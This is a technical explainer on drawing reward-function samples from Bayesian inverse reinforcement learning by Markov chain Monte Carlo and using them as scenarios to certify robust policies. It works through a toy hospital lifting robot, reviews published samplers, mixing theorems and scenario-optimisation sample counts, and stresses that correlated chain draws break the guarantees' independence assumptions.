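# Using Markov chain Monte Carlo reward samples from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning as scenarios

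## What the reward samples are and what the safety bound claims

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. The result is a reward function, which gives each situation a number, higher for situations the agent prefers. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) describes a method that returns a probability distribution over reward functions, called the reward posterior, instead of a single best guess. Nobody can write this distribution down exactly except in toy problems, so programs draw samples from it, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces each sample by making a small random change to the previous one. A planner can then treat each sampled reward function as a scenario, meaning a test that the agent's behaviour has to pass.

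Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Suppose its engineers have sampled 500 reward functions and found a way of lifting that performs acceptably under all of them. Depending on how they obtained the samples, this result can support a safety claim stated with two probabilities. That claim is weaker than a guarantee that the lift is acceptable under the nurses' true reward function, which may not be among the 500.

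### Rewards, policies and returns

The usual model of the robot's situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random, and its expected return is the average discounted sum of rewards from following it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the engineers know every part of the decision process except R.

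Most of the work on sampled rewards assumes that R is a weighted sum of known features of the state, a form that Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also used. With k features φ₁, …, φₖ and unknown weights w, the reward of state s is w·φ(s). The weights then come out of the sum over time:

expected return of π = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

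The vector μ(π) holds the policy's expected feature counts, the discounted total of each feature that the policy is expected to encounter. It does not depend on the reward, so the engineers can compute it once and get the return under any sampled reward with a single dot product. The reward must be linear in the features, but the features can be complicated nonlinear functions of the state.

A toy version of the lifting robot has two features, one that equals 1 while the patient is in motion and one that equals 1 while the robot presses hard on the patient. Both are costs. Write −m for the weight on motion and −(1−m) for the weight on pressure, with m somewhere between 0 and 1. The robot makes one choice, at the start. A fast lift takes two steps, both with hard pressure, and a slow lift takes four steps with none. With γ = 0.9:

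| Policy | Motion count | Pressure count | Return if m = 0.2 | Return if m = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast lift | 1.9 | 1.9 | −1.90 | −1.90 |
| Slow lift | 3.439 | 0 | −0.69 | −2.41 |

The loss of a policy under a given reward function, also called regret, is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return. The slow lift's loss is 3.439m − 1.9 when that number is positive and zero otherwise, so it is zero at m = 0.2 and 0.51 at m = 0.7. If the hospital tolerates a loss of up to 0.3, the slow lift is acceptable only when m is at most about 0.64. Brown and Niekum note that their method would work equally well with any other measure of loss that is a function of a policy and a reward.

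### From demonstrations to a distribution over rewards

A nurse who always chose the slow lift would be acting optimally for every m below 0.55, so we cannot determine m by watching her. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. For example, the reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Ramachandran and Amir illustrate the problem with four states, where the expert keeps taking an action that leads at random to one of three states. A high reward in any one of the three would explain the behaviour. More data of the same kind do not always help, because, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note, even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

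Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′ changes no loss. The added terms cancel along a trajectory except for −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this potential shaping in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Scale causes more trouble, because multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the optimal policy unchanged but multiplies every loss by ten. A tolerance of 0.3 therefore has no fixed meaning until the scale is set. Brown and Niekum set it by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, as the toy robot's weights already do.

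The Bayesian method weighs the remaining candidates against each other. Bayes' rule makes the posterior probability of a reward function R, given demonstrations D, proportional to the prior probability of R times the probability of D if R were true:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R)

The prior can be uniform, or it can carry domain knowledge, for instance that most states have negligible reward. The other factor, the likelihood, needs a model of the demonstrator. The standard choice is the softmax or Boltzmann model, under which the demonstrator picks action a in state s with probability

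P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ∗(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ∗(s, b))

Here Q∗(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The likelihood of the demonstrations is the product of these probabilities over the observed state-action pairs. The parameter β is the demonstrator's assumed rationality. At β = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows the model approaches a demonstrator who never errs. Since Q∗ is proportional to the weights, multiplying β by ten has the same effect on the likelihood as multiplying the weights by ten. Once the scale of the weights is fixed, β alone controls how much the likelihood differs between rewards.

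Suppose the nurses demonstrate three lifts, all slow. With β = 1, a nurse whose m is 0.2 chooses the slow lift with probability 0.77, and a nurse whose m is 0.7 chooses it with probability 0.38. Three slow lifts are about 8.6 times as probable when m is 0.2 as when it is 0.7. With β = 5, the ratio is about 2,500.

### What a certificate states

The simplest use of the posterior is to average over it. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest average loss is the optimal policy for the posterior's mean reward. That policy can still do badly under a minority of the plausible rewards. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) warn in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that averaging can produce overly optimistic behaviour in fields like medicine and driving. Planning for the worst conceivable reward can instead produce overly cautious behaviour, and they give the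 example of a robot that avoids every unfamiliar patch of red floor because it might be lava. Requiring acceptable loss under each of a finite set of sampled rewards is an intermediate approach, with a guarantee that covers all but a small part of the posterior's probability.

The violation probability of a policy is the posterior probability of the reward functions under which the policy's loss exceeds its stated bound. For the slow lift, with a bound of 0.3, it is the posterior probability that m is above 0.64. The letter ε stands for the violation probability the hospital is willing to tolerate.

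In a realistic problem the engineers cannot compute the violation probability. They have the 500 samples, and they chose the policy because it passed on those samples. A different run of the sampler would have given them different rewards, perhaps a different policy, and so a different violation probability. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) notes that in scenario methods generally, the violation probability of the solution is a random variable before sampling. An unlucky set of samples can miss a region of rewards where the chosen policy does badly. The failure probability δ is the chance of certifying a policy whose violation probability exceeds ε. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019), which applies scenario methods to scheduling power plants, describes δ as the risk of drawing a "bad" set of scenarios.

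A certificate puts the two together. It is the statement that, with confidence 1−δ, the violation probability is at most ε.

If ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, and a thousand teams start from the same posterior and each draw their own samples, on average at most ten will certify a policy whose violation probability is above 5%. The other certified policies can still exceed the loss bound on up to 5% of the posterior, and the certificate does not limit how large the loss is there. Brown and colleagues likewise criticize guarantees that consist of a single quantile for ignoring rare but catastrophic outcomes.

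So δ accounts for randomness in the sampling, and ε accounts for uncertainty about what the nurses want. If the engineers run the sampler and then draw a fresh reward from the posterior, the probability that they certify a policy and it exceeds its bound under that reward is at most ε + δ, or 6% here. Reporting δ and ε separately is more informative because they have different remedies. More sampling can reduce δ, and it can also support a smaller ε if the policy's posterior probability of exceeding the bound is low enough. But sampling can't reduce the uncertainty about the reward itself. The engineers need more demonstrations for that, which Brown and Niekum recommend when the bound for the hospital robot is too high.

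Notation differs between papers, which can mislead readers. Brown and Niekum bound the α-quantile of the loss, where α is 1−ε, and write c for the demonstrator's rationality. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses ε for the tolerated loss and δ for the posterior probability of exceeding it, so its δ is a violation probability, not the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. Papers on scenario optimisation often write β for the failure probability.

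Everything in a certificate is relative to the posterior. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) stresses that the scenario guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it holds whatever distribution the samples come from. This is convenient because reward posteriors can have awkward shapes, but it also means that the guarantee holds even if the posterior is wrong.

In the toy robot example, the same data can give very different results depending on the assumed β. With a uniform prior on m and three slow demonstrations, the violation probability of the slow lift is 4.6% if the engineers assume β = 1 and 0.03% if they assume β = 5. With ε = 0.01, the lift fails under β = 1 and passes easily under β = 5. A certificate from the β = 5 posterior would be correct about that posterior, but the hospital could learn about the nurses from it only if β = 5 describes them.

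The same caution applies to the prior, the features and the model of the environment. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

### Where the samples come from

Drawing independent samples from the posterior would require either some shortcut or its normalising constant, which is a sum or integral over every possible reward function. Comparing two reward functions is much easier, because the constant cancels from the ratio of their posterior probabilities, leaving only the prior and the softmax likelihood of each.

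A Markov chain sampler needs only the ratio of posterior probabilities between two reward functions. It starts at one reward function and proposes a nearby one. If the proposal has higher posterior probability, the sampler moves there. If the proposal is 0.8 times as probable, the sampler moves with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays. Either way, it records its current reward function as the next sample and repeats. With suitable proposals, the share of samples in each region approaches that region's posterior probability as the chain runs longer. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such chains can sample from the true posterior but scale poorly to high-dimensional problems.

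The recorded samples are not independent. Each move is short, so the next reward function is close to the last one, and when the sampler rejects a proposal, it records the current reward function again.

Suppose the chain for the toy robot runs with β = 1, starts at m = 0.20, and proposes steps of 0.01 up or down with equal probability. The chain accepts a proposed move from 0.20 to 0.21 with probability 0.98, but the region where the slow lift becomes unacceptable, above m = 0.64, is 44 net steps away. A plain random walk gets that far within 500 steps only about one time in twenty, and this chain does so less often because the posterior falls as m rises.

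Five hundred independent draws would contain about 23 reward functions from that region. The chain will usually produce none, so the slow lift will pass all 500 tests even though its violation probability is 4.6%. The theorems of scenario optimisation assume independent draws. An engineer who treated these 500 samples as independent would report, with 95% confidence, a violation probability below 1%, when the true value is more than four times that limit.

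## Drawing reward samples with a Markov chain

The chain for the toy robot was a simple case of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the usual way to draw reward functions from the posterior. In a larger problem, each step also requires solving a planning problem, so the draws are computationally demanding as well as correlated.

### One step of the chain

Suppose the chain is currently at a reward function with weights w. The program then does the following:

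1. It proposes new weights w′ by making a small random change to w.
2. It solves the decision process for the reward w′·φ(s), which gives the optimal Q-value of every action in every state.
3. It uses those Q-values to compute the softmax likelihood of the demonstrations and multiplies it by the prior probability of w′, which gives the posterior probability of w′ up to the unknown constant.
4. It accepts w′ with probability min{1, P(w′ | D) q(w | w′) / [P(w | D) q(w′ | w)]}, where q(w′ | w) is the probability of proposing w′ from w. If the proposal is symmetric, the two q terms cancel.
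5. If it accepts, it records w′ as the next draw. If it rejects, it records w again.

For the toy robot with β = 1, suppose the chain is at m = 0.20 and the program proposes m = 0.30. A nurse chooses the slow lift with probability 0.771 under the current reward and 0.704 under the proposed one. The nurses demonstrated three slow lifts, so the ratio is (0.704/0.771)³, and the program accepts the proposal with probability 0.76.

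The second step needs accurate planning. If the Q-values are wrong by up to 0.01, the log probability of a demonstrated action can be wrong by up to 0.02β. With β = 100, which Brown and Niekum used for perfect demonstrations, the probability of each demonstrated action can be off by a factor of up to 7.4. A program that stops planning early can therefore sample from a noticeably different posterior. So can a program that estimates the Q-values by trial and error, as Brown and Niekum did in a driving simulator.

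The method depends on the repeats in the fifth step. Suppose there are only two possible reward functions, A and B, that A is twice as probable as B, and that the program always proposes switching to the other one. From B it always moves to A, and from A it moves to B half the time. In the long run it spends two thirds of its steps at A, which matches A's probability, because it records A again whenever it stays there. Deleting the repeats would leave the list A, B, A, B, which gives the two reward functions equal weight.

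For a robust planner, however, a repeated reward function adds no new constraint, because a policy that satisfies the constraint once satisfies it every time. The engineers therefore can't count repeats as separate tests, although deleting them would distort the distribution.

### PolicyWalk

Solving the decision process from scratch at every step would be slow. Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk sampler avoids most of this work. It gives each state its own reward, restricts the rewards to a grid, and at each step proposes a neighbouring grid point.

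The saving comes from remembering the policy that was optimal for the current reward. For a fixed policy π, the values of the states are a linear function of the reward:

V^π = (I − γT^π)⁻¹R

Here R is the vector of rewards, and T^π is the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows π. The program can therefore compute the old policy's Q-values under the proposed reward by matrix multiplication, without planning. It then checks whether any action in any state has a higher Q-value than the action the old policy takes there. If none does, the old policy is still optimal and the program already has the Q-values it needs.

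If there is a better action, the program starts from the old policy and runs policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions. Ramachandran and Amir point out that the new optimal policy usually differs only slightly from the old one, so a few rounds are enough. In the toy problem, the program would need a new policy only when the chain crosses m = 0.55, where the fast lift becomes better than the slow one.

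PolicyWalk needs less computation per step than a plain grid walk, but its draws are just as correlated because it proposes the same neighbours and accepts them with the same probabilities.

### Settings in published work

Later researchers adapted PolicyWalk to rewards that are weighted sums of features, with the weights scaled to a fixed size. Brown and Niekum's program goes through the weights in pairs and shifts 0.01 of absolute weight from one member of each pair to the other, in a random direction, so the absolute weights still sum to 1. Brown and colleagues introduced BROIL, a planning method that trades off a policy's average return against its return under the worst few per cent of sampled rewards. To sample rewards, they add Gaussian noise to the weights and rescale them so that their squares sum to 1.

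| Setting | Brown and Niekum | Brown and colleagues (BROIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed rationality β | 100 for perfect demonstrations | 10 |
| Proposal | Steps of 0.01 along each pair of weights | Gaussian, standard deviation 0.2 |
| Acceptance rate | Not stated | Near 0.4 |
| Burn-in | 100 draws | 500 draws |
| Thinning | Every 20th draw kept | Every 5th draw kept |
| Samples | About 495, from 10,000 steps | 2,000 |
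| Effective sample size | Not reported | Not reported |
| Convergence diagnostic | Not reported | Not reported |

Burn-in means discarding the early draws, which still depend on where the chain started. Thinning means keeping only draws at a fixed interval, and the two teams kept every 20th or every 5th draw to reduce the correlation between draws. Neither team published a measurement of whether this was enough, such as an effective sample size, which estimates how many independent draws would give as much information as the draws they kept.

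Brown and colleagues also do not say whether they counted the 2,000 samples before or after thinning. The chain ran for about 10,500 steps if they counted after thinning, but if they counted before, the planner had only about 300 reward functions.

Rough arithmetic suggests that the kept draws could still be correlated. The grid worlds of Brown and Niekum have eight features, so each weight belongs to seven pairs. If the program visits every pair once per proposal, one proposal typically changes a weight by √7 × 0.01, or about 0.026. Twenty proposals change it by about 0.12, even if the program accepts all of them. Where the demonstrations determine a weight closely, 0.12 may be plenty. But if they leave a weight uncertain over a range of 0.5, a random walk needs roughly 18 kept draws to cross it, and more if the program rejects some proposals. The uncertain weights matter most to a robust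 planner because they are the ones that can make a policy fail.

The BROIL chain takes larger steps, but it rejects about 60% of its proposals. Two successive kept draws are identical if the program rejects all five proposals between them, which happens with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. In a list of 2,000 kept draws, about 155 would be exact copies of the one before. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the acceptance rate varies and the chain stays longer where the rate is low.

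Brown and Niekum also removed duplicate state-action pairs from the demonstrations, because they found the likelihood was sensitive to pairs that appeared much more often than others. Removing duplicates changes the posterior. For the toy robot, it would reduce the three slow lifts to one. With β = 1 and a loss bound of 0.3, the violation probability of the slow lift would rise from 4.6% to about 20%. Engineers who reuse published code should check for such steps before they interpret a certificate.

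Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use reward samples to let a robot determine when it has seen enough demonstrations. They give no chain length, burn-in or thinning interval. Their program adjusts its step size as it runs to reach a target acceptance rate. According to their appendix, it shortens its steps when the acceptance rate is too high. Programs usually lengthen them in that case, since shorter steps raise the rate further. This may only be an error in the description.

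### The rapid-mixing theorem

Trinh and colleagues defend the use of a Markov chain by citing "rapid finite-time mixing guarantees" for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. These guarantees come from a theorem by Ramachandran and Amir that holds only under narrow conditions. The missing diagnostics would matter less if the guarantees held in general.

A chain mixes as it forgets its starting point and its draws come to follow the posterior. Mixing is rapid if the number of steps required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The theorem concerns a problem with n states, each with its own reward, under these conditions:

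- The prior is uniform over the cube in which every state's reward lies between −R_max and R_max.
- R_max shrinks at least as fast as 1/n as the number of states grows.
- The chain moves between neighbouring points of a grid, as PolicyWalk does.

The chain then comes within a chosen error η of the posterior after a number of steps of order n² log(1/η).

The proof uses a lemma by Applegate and Kannan about distributions whose log density f is almost concave. This means that for any two points x and y, and any λ between 0 and 1,

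f(λx + (1−λ)y) ≥ λf(x) + (1−λ)f(y) − v

If v is zero, the distribution has no valleys between peaks. A positive v allows them, and the lemma's bound on the number of steps grows in proportion to e^(2v), because a chain rarely crosses a deep valley.

In the proof, f is β times the sum of the optimal Q-values of the demonstrated actions. An optimal Q-value is the largest of many linear functions of the reward, one for each policy. The largest of several linear functions is convex, which is the opposite of what the lemma needs. Ramachandran and Amir solve this by limiting how much f can vary at all. No Q-value can be larger in size than R_max/(1−γ), and from this they derive

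v = 2βn R_max/(1−γ)

If R_max is proportional to 1/n, then v stays constant as the number of states grows, and only the factor n² log(1/η) remains.

But this constant can be very large. With R_max = 1/n, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, v is 20 and e^(2v) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. So the theorem describes how the number of steps grows with the number of states, but it doesn't give a useful step count for any particular problem.

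Rescaling the rewards after averaging them does not change the optimal policy, so Ramachandran and Amir argue that the limit on R_max is not really a restriction. But shrinking the rewards at a fixed β does change the posterior, because it makes the assumed demonstrator closer to random. In the toy problem, dividing the weights by ten reduces the likelihood ratio between m = 0.2 and m = 0.7 from 8.6 to 1.3. The engineers could recover the original posterior by multiplying β by ten, but that would also return v to its original value.

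The posteriors in applied work are much too sharply peaked for the theorem to be useful. Brown and Niekum mention earlier studies that set β between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations. In their own grid worlds, β is 100, γ is 0.9 and rewards can be as large as 1. With these values, v is 2,000 even for a single-action demonstration, and the bound on the number of steps has more than 1,700 digits.

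The theorem doesn't apply to normalised weights, because the lemma's inequality compares f at two points with f at a point between them, and that point can lie outside the set of permitted rewards. For example, the midpoint between two opposite weight vectors is the zero vector, which does not have the required size. The samplers of Brown and Niekum, Brown and colleagues, and Trinh and colleagues all normalise the weights, and none of them is the grid walk that the theorem covers.

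The proof also has two gaps. First, it treats the denominator of the softmax formula as a constant, although it depends on the reward. In the toy problem, leaving out the denominator would make three slow lifts 174 times as probable at m = 0.2 as at m = 0.7, when the correct ratio is 8.6. This gap can be repaired, because a similar argument works for the full softmax likelihood with v at most twice as large. Second, the proof assumes at most n demonstrated actions. With more demonstrations, v grows in proportion to their number and the guarantee weakens.

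The chains in these papers may have mixed quickly even though the upper bound is too large to be useful, and Trinh and colleagues are right that a well-built chain eventually converges to the posterior. But the theorem gives no reason to think that 10,000 steps are enough, and Ramachandran and Amir say these posteriors typically have several peaks, which makes mixing harder. Engineers who need to know how well a chain has mixed have to measure it.

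### Sampling values instead of rewards

Planning at every step limits how long a chain can practically run. Brown and Niekum name this as one of the main drawbacks of their method. The problem is worse for Trinh and colleagues because their robot reruns the sampler after each new demonstration.

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the planning by reversing the calculation. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes a set of Q-values and derives the reward from them:

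R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

For example, suppose an action has a Q-value of −1.0 and always leads to a state whose best Q-value is −0.5. With γ = 0.9, its reward must be −1.0 + 0.45, or −0.55. Deriving rewards from Q-values takes only one line of arithmetic for each state and action, whereas computing Q-values from rewards requires a planning algorithm. The program then uses the Q-values to compute the likelihood and the derived rewards to compute the prior.

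The prior describes rewards, but the chain moves through Q-values. In matrix form, the two are related by R = (I − γP̄)Q, where P̄ holds the probabilities of each next state and action. The program therefore has to multiply the prior density by the determinant of I − γP̄, which accounts for how the mapping from Q-values to rewards stretches or compresses volume. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving the determinant out made no significant difference to their samples.

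The reversal also makes the gradient of the posterior easy to compute, which allows a better kind of proposal called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The program treats the current point as a particle, gives it a random push, and simulates its motion over a landscape where more probable points are lower. It then proposes the point where the particle ends up. This point can be far from the current one and still have a good chance of acceptance, so successive draws are less correlated.

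Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with PolicyWalk on square grids. They also built a version of PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals to separate the benefit of the better proposals from the benefit of avoiding planning. The table gives each sampler's time per effective sample, in seconds.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
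| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At these rates, PolicyWalk would take about 34 hours to collect the equivalent of 500 independent draws on the largest grid. The Hamiltonian version would take about two and a half hours, and ValueWalk between six and seven minutes. On that grid, the better proposals make sampling about 13 times faster, and sampling values instead of rewards makes it a further 24 times faster, approximately.

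Bajgar and colleagues also checked convergence on the smallest grid. They collected 1,000 draws from each of the two Hamiltonian samplers and reported R̂ values of at most 1.01 for every dimension. R̂, a standard diagnostic, compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain, and values close to 1 suggest that the chains agree. They collected a million draws from the original PolicyWalk because its draws were much more correlated. A statistical test found no significant difference between the PolicyWalk and ValueWalk samples for any of the nine rewards. Because the two samplers move so differently, they would be unlikely to agree if either had missed a large part of the posterior.

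This is much better evidence than a thinning interval alone, but it concerns the rewards of individual states. A certificate depends on how often the loss exceeds its bound, and a chain can be equivalent to fewer independent draws for estimating that frequency than for estimating an average reward.

ValueWalk would also need changes before it could replace Brown and Niekum's sampler. It requires the rewards and the values to have the same number of dimensions. If the reward is a weighted sum of eight features and the grid has 81 cells, almost no choice of values corresponds to a permitted reward, so ValueWalk can't propose values freely.

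For tasks with continuous states, Bajgar and colleagues replace the table of Q-values with a small neural network and sample its parameters. On three simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, this took 2 to 19 hours on one graphics processor.

Variational inference is a faster option that fits a simple distribution to the posterior instead of running a chain. The variational method AVRIL, by Chan and van der Schaar (2021), took between one and five minutes on the same control tasks. More recent work, including *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also takes this approach. Once the program has fitted the distribution, it can draw as many independent samples as the engineers want, which seems to remove the problem of correlated draws.

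Samples from AVRIL come from its fitted distribution, so a certificate based on them describes that distribution and not the posterior. On the nine-state grid, Bajgar and colleagues found that AVRIL's distributions for some states were much narrower than ValueWalk's. They made the true rewards, 10 at the goal and −30 at an unsafe square, extremely unlikely. The comparison was not entirely fair, because AVRIL did not use the grid's transition probabilities, but the distributions were narrow because AVRIL uses a single estimate of the Q-values and leaves out the uncertainty about them. Robust planning with such samples would almost never include a reward function as bad as the true one.

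## Computing a robust policy, and how many independent samples it needs

After sampling reward functions, the engineers must find a policy that does acceptably under all of them. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The number of samples needed for a certificate then depends on the number of features, not the number of states. All the sample counts below assume independent draws, which a Markov chain does not provide.

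### The robust policy as a linear program

The return is not a linear function of a policy's action probabilities, because an action taken now changes which states come later. It is linear in the policy's occupancies. The occupancy u(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. A list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy of some policy exactly when it satisfies a flow equation in every state:

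Σ_a u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_s′,a P(s | s′, a) u(s′, a)

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The left side counts visits to s, and the right side counts starts in s plus transitions into s. The expected feature counts, μ = Σ_s,a u(s, a)φ(s), are also linear in the occupancies.

Let w₁, …, w_N be the sampled weights, and let V∗(wᵢ) be the best achievable return under the i-th sample. The scenario problem is:

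minimise t, subject to V∗(wᵢ) − wᵢ·μ ≤ t for i = 1, …, N, the flow equations, and u ≥ 0

The left side of each constraint is the policy's loss under one sampled reward, so the program minimises the largest of the N losses. V∗(wᵢ) is a constant, and a sampler that plans at every step has already calculated it. After solving the program, the engineers recover the policy by dividing each u(s, a) by the total occupancy of state s, as Brown and colleagues do in BROIL.

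The smallest achievable t, written t∗, becomes the loss bound in the certificate. If t∗ is below the hospital's tolerance of 0.3, the certificate also holds with 0.3 as the bound, because any reward that makes the loss exceed 0.3 also makes it exceed t∗.

Suppose the sampled values of m, the toy robot's weight on motion, range from 0.02 to 0.70. The slow lift has a loss of 0.51 at m = 0.70, and the fast lift has a loss of 1.83 at m = 0.02. The linear program can also mix them. If the robot picks the slow lift with probability p, its loss is 0.507p at m = 0.70 and 1.831(1−p) at m = 0.02. Both losses are 0.40 at p = 0.78, so the program returns a policy that lifts slowly 78% of the time, with t∗ = 0.40. This worst-case loss is lower than that of either pure policy but still above the tolerance, so the engineers would need more demonstrations or a different way of lifting.

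### Counting the support scenarios

In this example, only the two extreme samples determine the solution. If the engineers deleted any number of the samples between them, the solution would stay the same. If they deleted the only sample at m = 0.70, p and t∗ would change. A scenario whose removal changes the solution is called a support scenario, and sample-count theorems depend on how many support scenarios there can be.

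A convex problem with d variables has at most d support scenarios if it has a solution. With two variables, for example, the lowest point of a region bounded by straight lines is usually a corner where two lines meet, and removing the other lines would not move it.

This limit is not very useful when applied directly to the linear program. A grid with 81 cells and four actions has 324 occupancy variables, and t brings the total to 325. With d = 325, the theorem below would require about 7,100 samples for ε = δ = 0.05.

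But the sampled constraints depend on the policy only through its k feature counts, so two policies with the same feature counts have the same loss under every reward. The engineers can therefore treat μ and t as the variables and restrict μ to the set of feature counts that some policy achieves. This set is convex because mixing two policies' occupancies mixes their feature counts. The problem now has d = k+1 variables, regardless of the number of states. With eight features, at most nine sampled rewards determine the solution.

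A general rule in *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari, 2017) leads to the same number. The paper defines the support rank of an uncertain constraint as the number of variables minus the dimension of the largest subspace that the constraint can never restrict, and proves that the number of support scenarios is at most the support rank. For linear constraints, the support rank is at most the dimension of the space spanned by all possible rows of coefficients. In the robust planning problem, each row has 325 entries, but the rows span at most k+1 dimensions because each is a weighted combination of the k feature vectors plus a fixed coefficient for t. The flow equations do not count towards the rank because they are the same for every sample.

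Sometimes d is smaller than k+1. In the toy problem, k+1 is 3, but the achievable feature counts lie on a line between the two lifts' feature counts, so the only variables are p and t, and d = 2. If every cell of a grid has exactly one of eight features, k+1 is 9, but the counts always add up to 1/(1−γ), so only seven of them are free and d = 8.

Several policies can have the same optimal t∗. The theorem assumes a unique solution, which the engineers can ensure by fixing a tie-breaking rule in advance, such as choosing the feature counts with the smallest Euclidean norm.

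### The theorem and where it uses independence

The calculation is simplest when the engineers choose the policy and loss bound before drawing any samples. If the policy's probability of violating the bound is above ε, each draw passes the test with probability below 1−ε, and N independent draws all pass with probability below (1−ε)^N. At ε = 0.05, (1−ε)^N falls below 5% at 59 draws.

This argument fails if the engineers choose the policy to suit the samples. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) outlines the usual remedy of enumerating the possible sets of support scenarios. If the engineers knew in advance that the first nine draws would be the support scenarios, those nine would determine the policy and the other N−9 would be fresh tests of it. Since they don't know which nine it will be, they can add up the failure probabilities for all the possible sets. The total is at most C(N,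 d)(1−ε)^(N−d), where C(N, d) is the number of ways to choose d draws from N. For d = 9 and ε = δ = 0.05, keeping this bound at or below δ requires about 1,040 draws.

Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, replaced this crude sum with a sharper bound. For a convex problem with d variables and N independent draws,

probability that the violation probability exceeds ε ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, d−1

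The right side is the probability that an event with probability ε happens fewer than d times in N independent trials. The bound is exact for problems that always have exactly d support scenarios, called fully supported problems, so no smaller bound can hold for all convex problems.

The proof for fully supported problems goes as follows:

1. Let F(α) be the probability that a policy computed from only d draws has a violation probability of at most α.
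2. Take m draws and pick d of them. They are the support scenarios exactly when the policy computed from them alone passes on the other m−d. If that policy's violation probability is α, it passes on all of these with probability (1−α)^(m−d).
3. Every set of d draws is equally likely to be the support set, and exactly one of them is. The C(m, d) probabilities therefore add up to 1: C(m, d) ∫ (1−α)^(m−d) dF(α) = 1.
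4. This equation holds for every m from d upwards, and the only distribution that satisfies all of these equations is F(α) = α^d.
5. For N draws, the failure probability is the same expression with the integral restricted to α above ε. With F(α) = α^d, it equals the binomial sum.

The proof uses independence twice. In the second step, independence justifies multiplying the m−d passing probabilities. In the third, it makes all the sets equally likely. Neither step holds for a Markov chain, because a draw that comes soon after a support scenario tends to resemble it, so the draw's position in the chain matters.

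The third step needs only symmetry between the draws, which Schildbach and colleagues use to give a shorter proof of a weaker result. If the engineers compute a policy from 286 draws and then draw one more reward, the policy exceeds its bound under the new reward exactly when that reward is a support scenario of the problem with all 287 draws. At most nine of the 287 are support scenarios, and the new draw is as likely as any other to be among them, so the probability that the policy exceeds its bound under the new reward is at most 9/287, or 3.1%. This probability is an average over the possible samples of 286 draws, whereas the Campi–Garatti theorem also limits the chance of drawing a sample whose policy exceeds its bound with more than a chosen probability.

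### Sample counts

To find the independent-sample count, the engineers choose ε and δ and look for the smallest N at which the binomial sum is at most δ. With δ = 0.05:

| Problem | d | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy fixed in advance | 1 | 59 | 299 |
| Toy robot, free to mix the two lifts | 2 | 93 | 473 |
| Policy optimised over 8 features | 9 | 286 | 1,441 |

The first row also applies if the engineers fix the policy but use the largest sampled loss as the bound. This is a scenario problem in which t is the only variable.

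Optimising the policy over eight features multiplies the number of independent samples needed by almost five. Around eight features, each additional feature adds about 25 samples at ε = 0.05. The number needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε, so halving ε roughly doubles it.

Increasing confidence takes comparatively few extra samples. For a fixed policy at ε = 0.05, reducing δ from 0.05 to 10⁻¹⁰ raises the number required from 59 to 449. *Foundations and Recent Developments in Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2016) recommends a δ this small so that engineers can treat the result as practically certain and focus on the other assumptions in their model. This is sensible advice for reward posteriors, where a wrong β can do much more damage than an unlucky sample. But δ only covers the chance that independent draws are unrepresentative, so reducing it does not correct for a chain that has not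 mixed.

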